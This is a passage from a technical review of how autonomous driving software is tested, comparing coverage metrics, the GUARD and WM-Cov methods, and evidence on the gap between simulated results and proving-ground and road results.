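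Some of the missing 68% had nothing to do with driving, such as the graphical interface and controllers that the tested configuration did not use. The more important explanation is that Autoware consists of many programs exchanging messages, and the vehicle's behaviour depends mostly on the data in those messages, so the same branches can run whether or not the car stops in time. However, this was one run with one tool, whose developers had already chosen to steer their search by driving quality instead of code coverage.

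*SafePlanner* (2026) reports higher figures for Apollo's planning software, with 83.63% of functions and 63.22% of decision outcomes covered. The researchers measured only the parts that choose a behaviour and generate a trajectory, and excluded code that no input could reach, code that only a configuration change would activate, and scenarios outside their scope. More than a third of the remaining decision outcomes still never occurred. The stage in which the car creeps forward had zero decision coverage because the simulated vehicle's settings always exceeded a threshold in the code. The researchers attribute the gaps mainly to edge cases and settings like these, and conclude that their scenarios were varied enough. A tester preparing a release would probably want those edge cases run.

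The developers' own tests leave larger gaps. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) examined the tests that come with Autoware and found runnable ones in eight of its ten modules. Where a test reached a function with branches, it usually covered over 75% of the lines, but the tests reached so few functions that overall coverage was low. The untested code included an important file for estimating the vehicle's position. Neither system is a finished commercial product. Tabani (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, also notes that much driving software was written for the mainstream market and not for cars. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the coverage a manufacturer achieves on its own braking code.

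### Neuron coverage

Since a single image can execute nearly all of a neural network's code, researchers looked for something inside the network to count. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a threshold t:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{neurons with scaled output above } t \text{ for at least one test input}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

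A full set of 10,000 test images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% neuron coverage on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Neuron coverage could therefore distinguish between test sets where code coverage could not. These figures do not show whether the sets with higher coverage also found more errors.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage fooled networks more often. They used eight networks, two of which predict a car's steering angle from camera images. To generate the suites, they took two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. Varying the settings produced 2,095 suites with over 200,000 images. Of 64 correlations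 between coverage and how often the networks were fooled, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

Neuron coverage also depends on the activation threshold. In an illustration by Harel-Canada and colleagues, one input to a six-neuron network gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. The experiment is also limited because fooling a network is not the same as causing a crash, and a steering error on a doctored image may not matter on the road. It is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to describe a set of ordinary road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless.

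Other groups reached similar conclusions, as the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) indicates. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation of misleading images with ordinary attack algorithms. Their results led them to doubt that the existing criteria were useful. Yang, Shi and colleagues revisited the question in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable findings. Researchers had generated their high-coverage test sets with algorithms that look for errors, so the errors they found were more likely due to the search than to the coverage.

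A newer criterion called neural coverage (NLC), published in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this creates other problems. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To prevent such drops, NLC ignores any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. With the ±5 tests first, it rises from 25 to 62.5, and with the ±10 tests first, it stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, test order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't say what percentage a test set has reached or set a target for stopping.

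### Why industry adopted code coverage

The evidence that code coverage predicts failures is not strong either. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection in ordinary programs. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) notes that even 100% MC/DC does not guarantee that a program is free of faults.

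One reason is that safety standards name coverage. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) reports that ISO 26262 assigns MC/DC to ASIL D and statement coverage to ASIL A. A supplier of braking software therefore has to explain any shortfall. In *Supporting ISO 26262 ASIL D software verification for EasyMile*, the software company Rapita Systems describes structural coverage analysis of a driverless-vehicle maker's hazard detection and braking software. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, but it shows the method in use on a driverless vehicle.

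Another reason is that an engineer can act on a coverage gap, either by adding the missing test or by showing that the code is unreachable. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool for this work and its use in an automotive case study. The tool proposes inputs that would reach uncovered code and helps engineers justify code that no input can reach. Engineers can't do the same for an inactive neuron, because it corresponds to no requirement and nobody knows what, if anything, should activate it.

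Code coverage still costs money. *SmartUnit* (2018) reports that engineers spend a lot of time designing MC/DC tests by hand. Tools have reduced the work of measuring coverage, which Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, describes as largely manual around 2000. The GCC compiler now measures MC/DC as of version 14. It uses a looser variant called masking MC/DC, which needs at least 2√n tests, rounded up, for a decision with n conditions, instead of n + 1. A decision with 36 conditions therefore needs at least 12 tests instead of 37. Kvalsvik cites work that found the variants generally equally good at exposing defects.

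### Situation coverage against random testing

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, by Hawkins and Alexander (2019), comes closest to a fair comparison of coverage-based and random testing. They built a simple simulated car that drives to a target through a small road network with parked and moving cars, then put faults into its software. One fault halved the range at which the car could see road markings, and another made it look for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking. Of 20 such faults, they used the seven that were easiest to trigger.

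The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps per repetition but simulated a map only if its situation class, one of 216, was not yet covered. The comparison method simulated every map it generated and had the same computing time. Hawkins and Alexander ran each map once with each fault and repeated the procedure five times.

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Situation classes covered (of 216) | about 170 | about 78 |
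| Seeded faults found (of 7) | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The guided method covered more than twice as many classes, but the difference in faults found was not significant, except for the two overtaking faults, which its runs found 16 percentage points more often. Its maps had longer routes on average, which gave the car more chances to overtake. In a further experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied situation coverage between 38% and 68% and found that it explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed a fault.

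The experiment could hardly have shown a large advantage for coverage, because random testing already found every fault. The car's software was also so immature that about a third of runs ended in an accident even without a seeded fault, and the researchers could not separate these accidents from the ones their faults caused. They chose easy faults because subtler ones would have been lost in this noise. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults appear only when several conditions occur together. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Tahir and Alexander later built a framework for junctions in the open-source simulator CARLA (*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021), which also uses the coverage criterion as a stopping rule.

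Tests can achieve high coverage without being the most useful. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing*, Franco-Vivo compares six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight 99-metre road. Some move at random, some step out when the car comes close, and some use a learned or optimised strategy. A test counts as interesting if a pedestrian gets into the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, the random kind produced interesting tests 3.8% of the time and the learned kind 16%. With five, the figures were 22.8% and 40.2%. Yet the random pedestrians had very high situation and action coverage, because their erratic movements were different in every test. Part of their lead in coverage comes from the set-up, which ends a test as soon as it becomes interesting and so leaves less time to accumulate coverage.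 The study also does not consider whether the car passed or failed, so it measures the quality of the tests and not the failures they find.

### GUARD: mapping where a vehicle passes and fails

In 2023, Tu, Suo and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto presented the most detailed comparison of scenario coverage methods in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, GUARD, uses a limited number of simulated tests to estimate where in a logical scenario's parameter space a vehicle passes, where it fails, and where the result is still unknown.

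The experiments used ten logical scenarios, including cut-ins, a braking lead vehicle, lane changes and merges from an on-ramp, each with five parameters. Every simulated test returned one number f, the smallest distance to a collision, and the vehicle passed if f was at least 1 metre. Each method could run 1,000 tests per scenario.

GUARD first rescales the parameters so that each runs from 0 to 1. It then runs 200 tests, each at the point where its prediction is least certain. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested point θ a most likely result μ and a standard deviation σ:

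$$\mu(\theta)=k(\theta,X)^{T}(K+\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}Y$$

$$\sigma^2(\theta)=k(\theta,\theta)-k(\theta,X)^{T}(K+\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}k(\theta,X)$$

Here X is the list of tested points, Y the distances measured there, and ε the noise in the measurements. The kernel k is high for two points close together and low for two points far apart, and K holds its values for all pairs of tested points. The prediction is thus a weighted combination of the measured distances, with the most weight on nearby tests, and σ is smaller near tested points.

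Suppose the only test so far is a cut-in in which the vehicle kept a distance of 4 metres, and that the model's standard deviation without test data is 2 metres. For a very similar cut-in, with a correlation of 0.9 to the tested one, the model predicts 3.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.87 metres, so a pass is almost certain. For a very different one, with a correlation of 0.2, it predicts 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 1.96 metres, and the probability of a pass is 46%.

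For the remaining 800 tests, GUARD each time picks the point with the highest value of

$$h(\theta)=\beta\,\sigma(\theta)-|\mu(\theta)-\gamma|$$

where γ is the 1-metre threshold and β is 0.5. The first term favours points the model knows little about, and the second favours points near the boundary between pass and fail. In the example, the similar cut-in scores about −2.2 and the different one 0.8, so GUARD would test the different one. After each test it updates the model, and after every 50 it refits the kernel to the results so far. This refitting matters at scale, since nobody could tune the model by hand for hundreds of logical scenarios. When Tu and colleagues removed both the rescaling and the refitting, GUARD no longer produced a usable map.

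At the end, GUARD labels a point a pass if its probability of passing is at least 70%, a fail if its probability of failing is at least 70%, and unknown otherwise. Coverage here means the share of the parameter space labeled pass or fail, whereas in t-way testing it means the share of required items that tests have exercised. Error recall is the share of the truly failing region that a method labels as failing, and the last column below is the share of "pass" labels that are wrong.

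| Method | Coverage | Error recall | Wrong "pass" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 values per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way, 30 values | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way, 12 values | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems, 6 values | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

HiddenGems also tests near the boundary but divides the space into boxes, and conformal inference sets the size of its boxes during testing. Two-way testing and GUARD had almost the same coverage, but GUARD identified more than twice as much of the failing region. The two-way method assumes that two tests with the same values for two parameters have the same outcome, even if the other three differ. The other methods did well with one or two parameters but did worse than GUARD as parameters were added and their boxes grew coarser. A larger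 test budget raised their coverage but hardly improved their accuracy.

GUARD estimated that the planner failed in 18.5% of the parameter space. A tester who labelled every point a pass without running any tests would therefore be wrong about as often as the two-way method's "pass" labels were, and would still report 100% coverage.

The 24.3% reflects how badly two-way testing predicted the outcomes of tests that nobody ran. It does not mean that two-way testing would miss three-quarters of the planner's faults. Nearly a fifth of the space fails, so any method that spreads 1,000 tests across it will find well over a hundred failures. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the planner has trouble with cut-ins.

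The comparison has other limits. Tu and colleagues tested one planner (the part of an ADS that decides how the vehicle moves), plus a more aggressive version of it in a side experiment. They simulated a fine grid once and filled in the points between by linear interpolation, instead of running a simulation for every test. Interpolated results are smooth, and a Gaussian process assumes smoothness, so the set-up may favour GUARD. The data also cannot contain an isolated failure between grid points. The researchers chose the settings of the rival methods too. Three-way testing with 12 values needs at least 1,728 tests to cover every three-way combination, but it had only 1,000. The researchers work for a company that would benefit from the method, though their description is detailed enough for others to repeat the test.

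Tu and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD handles only one safety measure at a time and cannot handle discrete parameters, such as vehicle type or number of lanes. Its computing needs are modest. At 30 seconds per test, 1,000 tests take a little over eight hours, and they mostly have to run one after another because the choice of each test depends on the previous result. A manufacturer with 200 logical scenarios could run 1,000 tests on each overnight, using 200 machines.

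The side experiment is the closest to what a release team does. GUARD estimated that the aggressive version failed in 24.0% of the space, against 18.5% for the original, and showed the regions where the aggressive version failed and the original passed. The researchers drew a concrete test from one of these regions, in which the aggressive planner changed lanes into merging traffic and crashed. A release team could use such a map to decide which changes to send back.

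### Coverage and the search for critical scenarios

Many researchers use an optimisation algorithm to alter a scenario until the vehicle crashes or nearly does, without trying to cover the scenario space. DriveFuzz, for example, does this with a driving-quality score. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) observes that most work on testing these systems aims to generate critical tests and that very few criteria consider normal operating conditions.

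A search can give engineers concrete crashes to fix, but if it finds none, they can't tell whether the vehicle is safe or the algorithm got stuck. Tu and colleagues mention one method that can turn a search that finds no crashes into evidence of safety. It also uses a Gaussian process, and the vehicle passes everywhere if the lower limit of the predicted safety measure stays positive throughout the space. This works only for a vehicle that has no failures in that scenario.

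Tu and colleagues also tried GUARD with three rules that target the worst failures instead of the boundary. Error recall fell from 58.9% to between 49.0% and 52.4%, and wrong "pass" labels rose from 5.9% to between 6.0% and 8.2%. These losses are small and partly within the spread between repeated trials, which was about five percentage points for recall. They suggest that the failing regions were so small that severe failures lay close to the boundary. The failure-seeking versions still had about twice the error recall of two-way testing, so most of GUARD's advantage seems to come from the Gaussian process rather than from where it places its tests.

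For a developer, finding crashes to fix and mapping the space therefore compete less than the literature suggests. The same tests can do both, provided that someone fits a model to the results, including the passes.

### Coverage of recorded and generated traffic

Other recent methods measure how well a collection of traffic scenes covers the situations of interest. *SCOUT* (2025) describes two of them. PhysCov combines the vehicle's motion and sensor readings to estimate the region the vehicle could affect during a drive, and parameter coverage checks whether tests have exercised the variables behind the ADS's decisions. According to *SCOUT*, such methods are often hard to transfer because they depend on the details of one simulator or on an explicit model of the surroundings.

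Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each scene as a graph in which road users are nodes and their relations, such as following or driving alongside, are edges. They wrote 18 typical patterns and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes across both sets. The simulated traffic lacked many of the harder situations. A pattern in which a vehicle cuts out of a lane at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of recorded scenes and 0.3% of simulated ones. One car following another was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%.

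The method also finds gaps within a pattern. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, CARLA had too few neighbouring cars at 12 to 15 metres per second, which a check for the pattern alone would have missed. Even thousands of randomly generated scenes can thus miss ordinary urban situations. Mühlenstädt and Bause did not put an ADS into the scenes, so the number of failures in the missing situations is unknown.

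World models are learned simulators that generate the vehicle's surroundings, sometimes including camera images, and respond to the vehicle's actions. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *WM-Cov* that such a simulator may not produce what the tester asked for. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars. *WM-Cov* therefore separates requested coverage from realised coverage, which measures what happened in the run, and from valid coverage, which counts only plausible runs that do not repeat earlier ones. Wu works for the Chinese carmaker Changan, which helped fund the research.

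Of 1,219 alarming events from a generative traffic simulator, 230 were genuine failures of the driving system and 299 were genuine near-failures or other critical events. The other 690, more than half, were artefacts that gave no evidence about the vehicle, such as an emergency stop caused by a disconnected edge in the map. The study then compared ways of choosing 100 events from the pool.

| Rule for choosing 100 events | Coverage | Genuine failures | Artefacts or invalid |
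|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone did hardly better than chance, and choosing for risk alone found only a narrow range of failures. WM-Cov did well on both counts, but partly because its selection score subtracts a penalty for artefacts, which the researchers had labelled before running the comparison. The zero in the last column shows that the rule works if the labels are right. In practice, supplying those labels is the hard part. When Cui and colleagues checked 141 events, the initial and reviewed labels matched exactly for only 41%. Most of the mismatches came from disputes over what counts as a duplicate, and the labels did agree on which events were artefacts.

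Cui and colleagues also tried the accounting on an actual world model, with two planners, six kinds of weather or traffic, and runs of 5 or 7.5 seconds. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. One planner completed 72 of its 90 longer runs, and the other completed 58 of 90. In one cloudy-weather setting, the second planner gave no responses in the longer runs, although the simulator still produced files. A tester who counted requested runs would have reported full coverage for longer runs in which that planner never drove. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show how many runs would be enough for a release.

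### Smaller test sets

Manufacturers have to repeat their tests for each software version, so they also want to know which tests they can leave out. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) tested Apollo on small maps built from selected junctions. With eight junctions, line coverage of Apollo's planning component was only slightly lower than on an existing map of San Francisco.

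The saving is large, but it depends on how Apollo's planner classifies traffic. The planner sorts traffic into 16 scenario types, five of which were relevant to the experiment, and handles every junction of one type with the same strategy. It treats a right turn at a green light like driving straight on, and runs separate code only for a right turn at a red light. The lights in the experiment were always green, so that code never ran. On a real road, a car turning right at a green light may meet pedestrians crossing the side street. If the planner is wrong to treat two situations alike, reducing a test set by code coverage will tend to remove the test that would have revealed the error.

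WM-Cov's selection of 100 events is also a form of reduction, and its rule is to stop testing when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimate of the failure probability is precise enough. On a constructed pool of events, WM-Cov stopped after 66 events, while selecting for coverage alone took 109 and included artefacts. However, the tester sets the tolerances, so two companies could apply the same rule and stop at very different points. In both studies, the researchers measured what the smaller set preserved, line coverage in one and labelled failures in the other. Neither study followed a reduced set through several software versions to see which failures it missed.

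### From a better method to a release

Comparing test methods helps a developer choose between them but does not show whether the vehicle is ready. GUARD did best in its comparison, yet it missed 41% of the failing region, and about one in 17 of its "pass" labels was wrong. These figures also weight every point in the parameter space equally, whereas risk depends on how often a vehicle encounters those conditions.

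The systems in these experiments failed often. The simulated car crashed or left the road in a third of its runs without help, and Waabi's planner failed in nearly a fifth of the tested space. A system that is close to release should fail far more rarely. If the failing region took up a millionth of the parameter space, 1,000 random tests would have a 0.1% chance of hitting it. GUARD would do better only if the measured distance shrank gradually towards that region, because it could then use the trend to choose tests. If the failure came abruptly, as it might when a camera misses a motorcycle, the map would show a pass there.

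*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* raises the more basic objection that a vehicle can pass a test from one starting state and still fail if the test begins from a state it passed through on the way. For example, a car that has followed a lorry for ten seconds has had time to estimate the lorry's speed, but a car that meets the same lorry at the same distance for the first time has not. A pass therefore covers less than the tester might assume. The paper puts the required failure rate at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. By the formula behind the mileage argument, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300 million failure-free hours. GUARD's 1,000 tests of 30 seconds in each of ten scenarios amount to 83 hours.

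The rankings also may not carry over to other systems, since each of these studies tested only one or two planners or a simple research program. A more useful experiment would apply the competing methods to several past versions of a commercial ADS with known road records, and check whether the results would have identified the worse versions before release. A developer with archived software and fleet data could run it without more road testing.

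## Whether simulated results hold on the track and the road

Almost every test in those comparisons ran in a simulator, and high coverage is hard to reach any other way. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested one pedestrian crossing on a proving ground. About eight people needed half a day to set it up and another half-day for some 25 runs. At that rate, the 1,000 tests that GUARD runs overnight on one logical scenario would take 40 half-days.

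The simulation-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on a track or road. It can cause false alarms, where a failure occurs only in the simulator and wastes engineers' time. It can also cause false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but would fail on the road. False confidence is worse for a release decision because nobody looks for the failure. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap. Three-quarters proposed ways to reduce it, but only eight reported pass/fail rates or disengagement rates (how often the automation had to hand over or shut off). There is therefore little evidence on how often simulated and real-world tests agree on whether a system passes, and most of it comes from small experiments.

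### From the simulator to the proving ground

Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran Apollo both in the simulator and in a real Lincoln. In each run, the car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

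Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers took seven cases to the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had passed but were close to the unsafe region, and two had passed comfortably. The two unsafe cases were run eight times on the track. Five of those runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. The five cases that had passed were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

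One failure in 15 track runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28%. The simulator recorded roughly 1,270 passes and only about 26 failures. If one in 15 of those passes failed on the track, simulation would have missed about 85 failures. The real number is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs used cases chosen for being near the unsafe region.

A single track run can't show whether the simulator was right, because track results also vary between runs. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of this variation came from the equipment, which required the crew to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

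### Small cars and second simulators

Cheaper experiments use model cars. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues drove a 1/16-scale car round an 11-metre track and compared it with a simulated copy. Three neural networks steered while the researchers disturbed the camera image with blur, fog, noise and similar effects, in 285 combinations. The outcome was equally severe for the physical and simulated cars in 58% of the combinations, worse for the physical car in 27%, and worse for the simulated car in 15%. The physical car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 configurations in which the simulated car did not. But the researchers trained separate copies of each network for the simulator and the physical car, so differences between the copies may explain some of the mismatch.

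*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing the same two driving systems: pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop (a real car that receives simulated sensor data), mixed reality (real sensor data with virtual objects added), and real driving. One system was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images, and the other was a modular system that found obstacles with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor.

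On an easy course, the camera-based and modular systems both passed every run in every set-up. On a harder course, with an obstacle on a bend, the camera-based system failed all five simulated runs but passed all five real ones. The modular system passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of the eight real ones. In an unfamiliar room, the camera-based system passed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones. Only mixed reality gave the same number of failures as real driving in every case.

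Results can also differ between simulators. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested an industrial pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a search algorithm to generate 400 collisions or near misses on a plain straight road in each simulator, then re-ran them in the other. Of the 229 failures to detect the pedestrian found in PreScan, 78 recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the PreScan failures that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. The only diagnosis that both simulators supported was that the system failed at speeds above 72 km/h.

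| Experiment | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that held |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, simulator to proving ground | 5 of 8 runs | 14 of 15 runs |
| *Mind the Gap!*, simulator to small car | – | 61 of 86 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, camera-based system, simulator to small car | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 8 runs |
| The same, modular system | no failures in simulation | 12 of 16 runs |
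| Borg and colleagues, PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 | 133 of 171 |
| The same, Pro-SiVIC to PreScan | 212 of 236 | 164 of 164 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose their tests differently. Search algorithms look for scenarios at the edge of failure, where a small difference between models can change whether the vehicle passes. They probably also find scenarios that depend on the quirks of one simulator.

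Using several simulators may help. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators and predicted a lane-keeping network's failures better than either did alone. But it checked these predictions against a digital twin, which is itself a simulation, and two simulators can share an error.

### Averages from real roads

Simulated and real results agree best for drives on real roads. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the chip maker NVIDIA, recreated 138 junction drives and 75 drives on curved roads in a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scene. The correlation between real and simulated values exceeded 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

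They used this to estimate average real performance from fewer real drives:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here F is the value measured on the road, G the simulated value for the same drive, G′ the simulated value for each of k further drives, and β a weight that grows with the correlation. The second sum is an average over many simulations, and the first corrects it using the drives that were both made on the road and simulated. For the closest distance at junctions, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives would have. For a walking robot, whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, the same method did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

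Luo and colleagues point out that they estimate averages, not rare failures. A car that keeps an average of ten metres from other vehicles could still hit one motorcycle in a thousand encounters. The same driving policy also produced both the real and simulated drives, so the simulated car was unlikely to stray far from the recorded path, which is probably the easiest case for a simulator of this kind.

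### Where the gap comes from

On the small car, the modular system passed all eight runs on the harder course, both in simulation and in reality, when the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, so its four real-world failures came from obstacle detection. Fremont and colleagues traced their collision to Apollo's failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They list sparser simulated LiDAR data and artificial camera images among the possible reasons why the simulator and track results differed. Bad weather is harder to reproduce, and only three of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray. If a simulator leaves out the spray, the motorway pilot will recognise the motorcycle in time and pass the simulated test.

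Simulated vehicle dynamics can also be far off. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated small car travelled 30% farther than the real one. The simulated car's braking distance was 12% shorter, and its left turning radius was 45% smaller. Putting the real car in the loop removed most of these errors, but the camera-based system still failed all five runs on the harder course because it received simulated images.

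The software's timing depends on the computer that runs it, and at 130 km/h a delay of a tenth of a second lets the car travel another 3.6 metres before it brakes. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, the warning system could not keep up with Pro-SiVIC and lost about one message in five, so they repeated each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. Fremont and colleagues ran Apollo on different hardware in the car and in the simulator. Five of their simulations with identical settings produced different trajectories, although the simulator itself was deterministic. The small-car experiments could not expose delays in an on-board computer, because both driving systems ran on a workstation.

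Simulation produces errors when other road users do not react to the vehicle being tested. Suppose engineers replay a recorded motorway drive and the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did. The car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the vehicle, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make unsafe driving look safe, which is more dangerous. If a recorded driver made room for a merging car, the replayed one will do so again, however aggressively the software merges. Proving grounds have the same problem, because a dummy on a platform also follows a programmed path.

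### What each kind of simulation can test

| Kind of simulation | What the driving software receives | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded sensor data that its decisions cannot change | Perception under real sensor noise | The consequences of its decisions |
| Object simulation | Positions and speeds of other road users | Planning, in very large numbers of scenarios | Missed or late detections |
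| Rendered sensors | Images and LiDAR data from a hand-built 3D world | The whole system in staged scenes | Sensor effects the renderer omits |
| Neural reconstruction | Images rebuilt from a recorded drive, from new viewpoints | The whole system in real places | Behaviour far from the recorded path |
| World model | Surroundings generated by a learned model | The whole system in scenes nobody recorded | Whether the scene is physically plausible |
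| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | A real vehicle in staged dangers | Large numbers of scenarios, as it runs in real time |

Engineers can use log replay to check whether a new version still detects everything in old recordings, but a network that scores well there may drive badly. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between such scores and driving performance in photorealistic neural simulators, where the vehicle's actions change what it sees next. This is probably because small errors add up and carry the car into positions the recording does not contain.

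Object simulation suits the large scenario grids of coverage testing because it skips the images, but it can therefore miss failures of the complete system. The planner passed every run when it received the true obstacle positions, while the complete system failed half of its real runs.

Engineers need simulated sensor data to test end-to-end systems, which have no separate planner that can be fed objects directly. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses traffic recorded by roadside sensors to build scenarios in digital copies of the same junctions in CARLA. Newer tools such as AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey reconstruct recorded scenes and render what the cameras would see along whatever path the software chooses. Even if the images are realistic, the traffic may not be. In the AlpaSim tests described in *Lao Siji* (2026), the other road users replay the recording. A run scores zero for a collision only if the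 tested vehicle is at fault. This should remove some false alarms, but it does not correct for replayed drivers who make room whatever the tested vehicle does.

World models can generate scenes that nobody has filmed and traffic that reacts to the vehicle, but a model that matches recorded drives may still be wrong once the vehicle departs from them. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Engineers also have to filter out artefacts, as in the WM-Cov study.

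### What remains of 95% coverage

Suppose a manufacturer lists 1,000 concrete scenarios and runs 950 of them in simulation. Engineers fix every problem they find until all 950 pass, and the manufacturer reports 95% scenario coverage. The team then repeats 100 randomly chosen passes on a proving ground, and five fail. These numbers are invented.

If 5% of simulated passes fail on the track, about 48 of the 950 scenarios contain a hidden failure. The passes that hold make up

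$$0.95\times(1-0.05)\approx 0.90$$

of the list. Nobody knows which 48 scenarios are the bad ones, and the 5% is itself uncertain. Five failures in 100 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 10%, which would leave 85%. At the 29% found with the small car in *Mind the Gap!*, only 67% would remain.

The same reasoning limits any estimate of risk from simulation. Let s be the share of scenarios that fail in simulation, r the share of those failures that recur on the road, and q the share of simulated passes that fail there. The failure probability on the road is then

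$$s\,r+(1-s)\,q$$

Running more simulations makes s more precise but provides no information about q. To show at 95% confidence that q is below 1%, the team needs to run 299 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track without a failure. At 25 runs per half-day, that takes 12 half-days of driving, plus the time to set up each new layout. Showing that q is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 120 half-days. A system ready for release should fail much less often than that, so a few hundred track runs are too few to establish its safety, even alongside a million simulated passes.

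Engineers can find failures that simulation missed faster by first repeating on the track the simulated passes in which the network was most uncertain. *Mind the Gap!* measured each network's uncertainty during the simulated runs. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes would have exposed 21 of the 25 physical failures, whereas a random half would expose 12 or 13 on average. But tests selected this way overstate q, so a team also needs a random sample to estimate it.

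### Validity for a stated purpose

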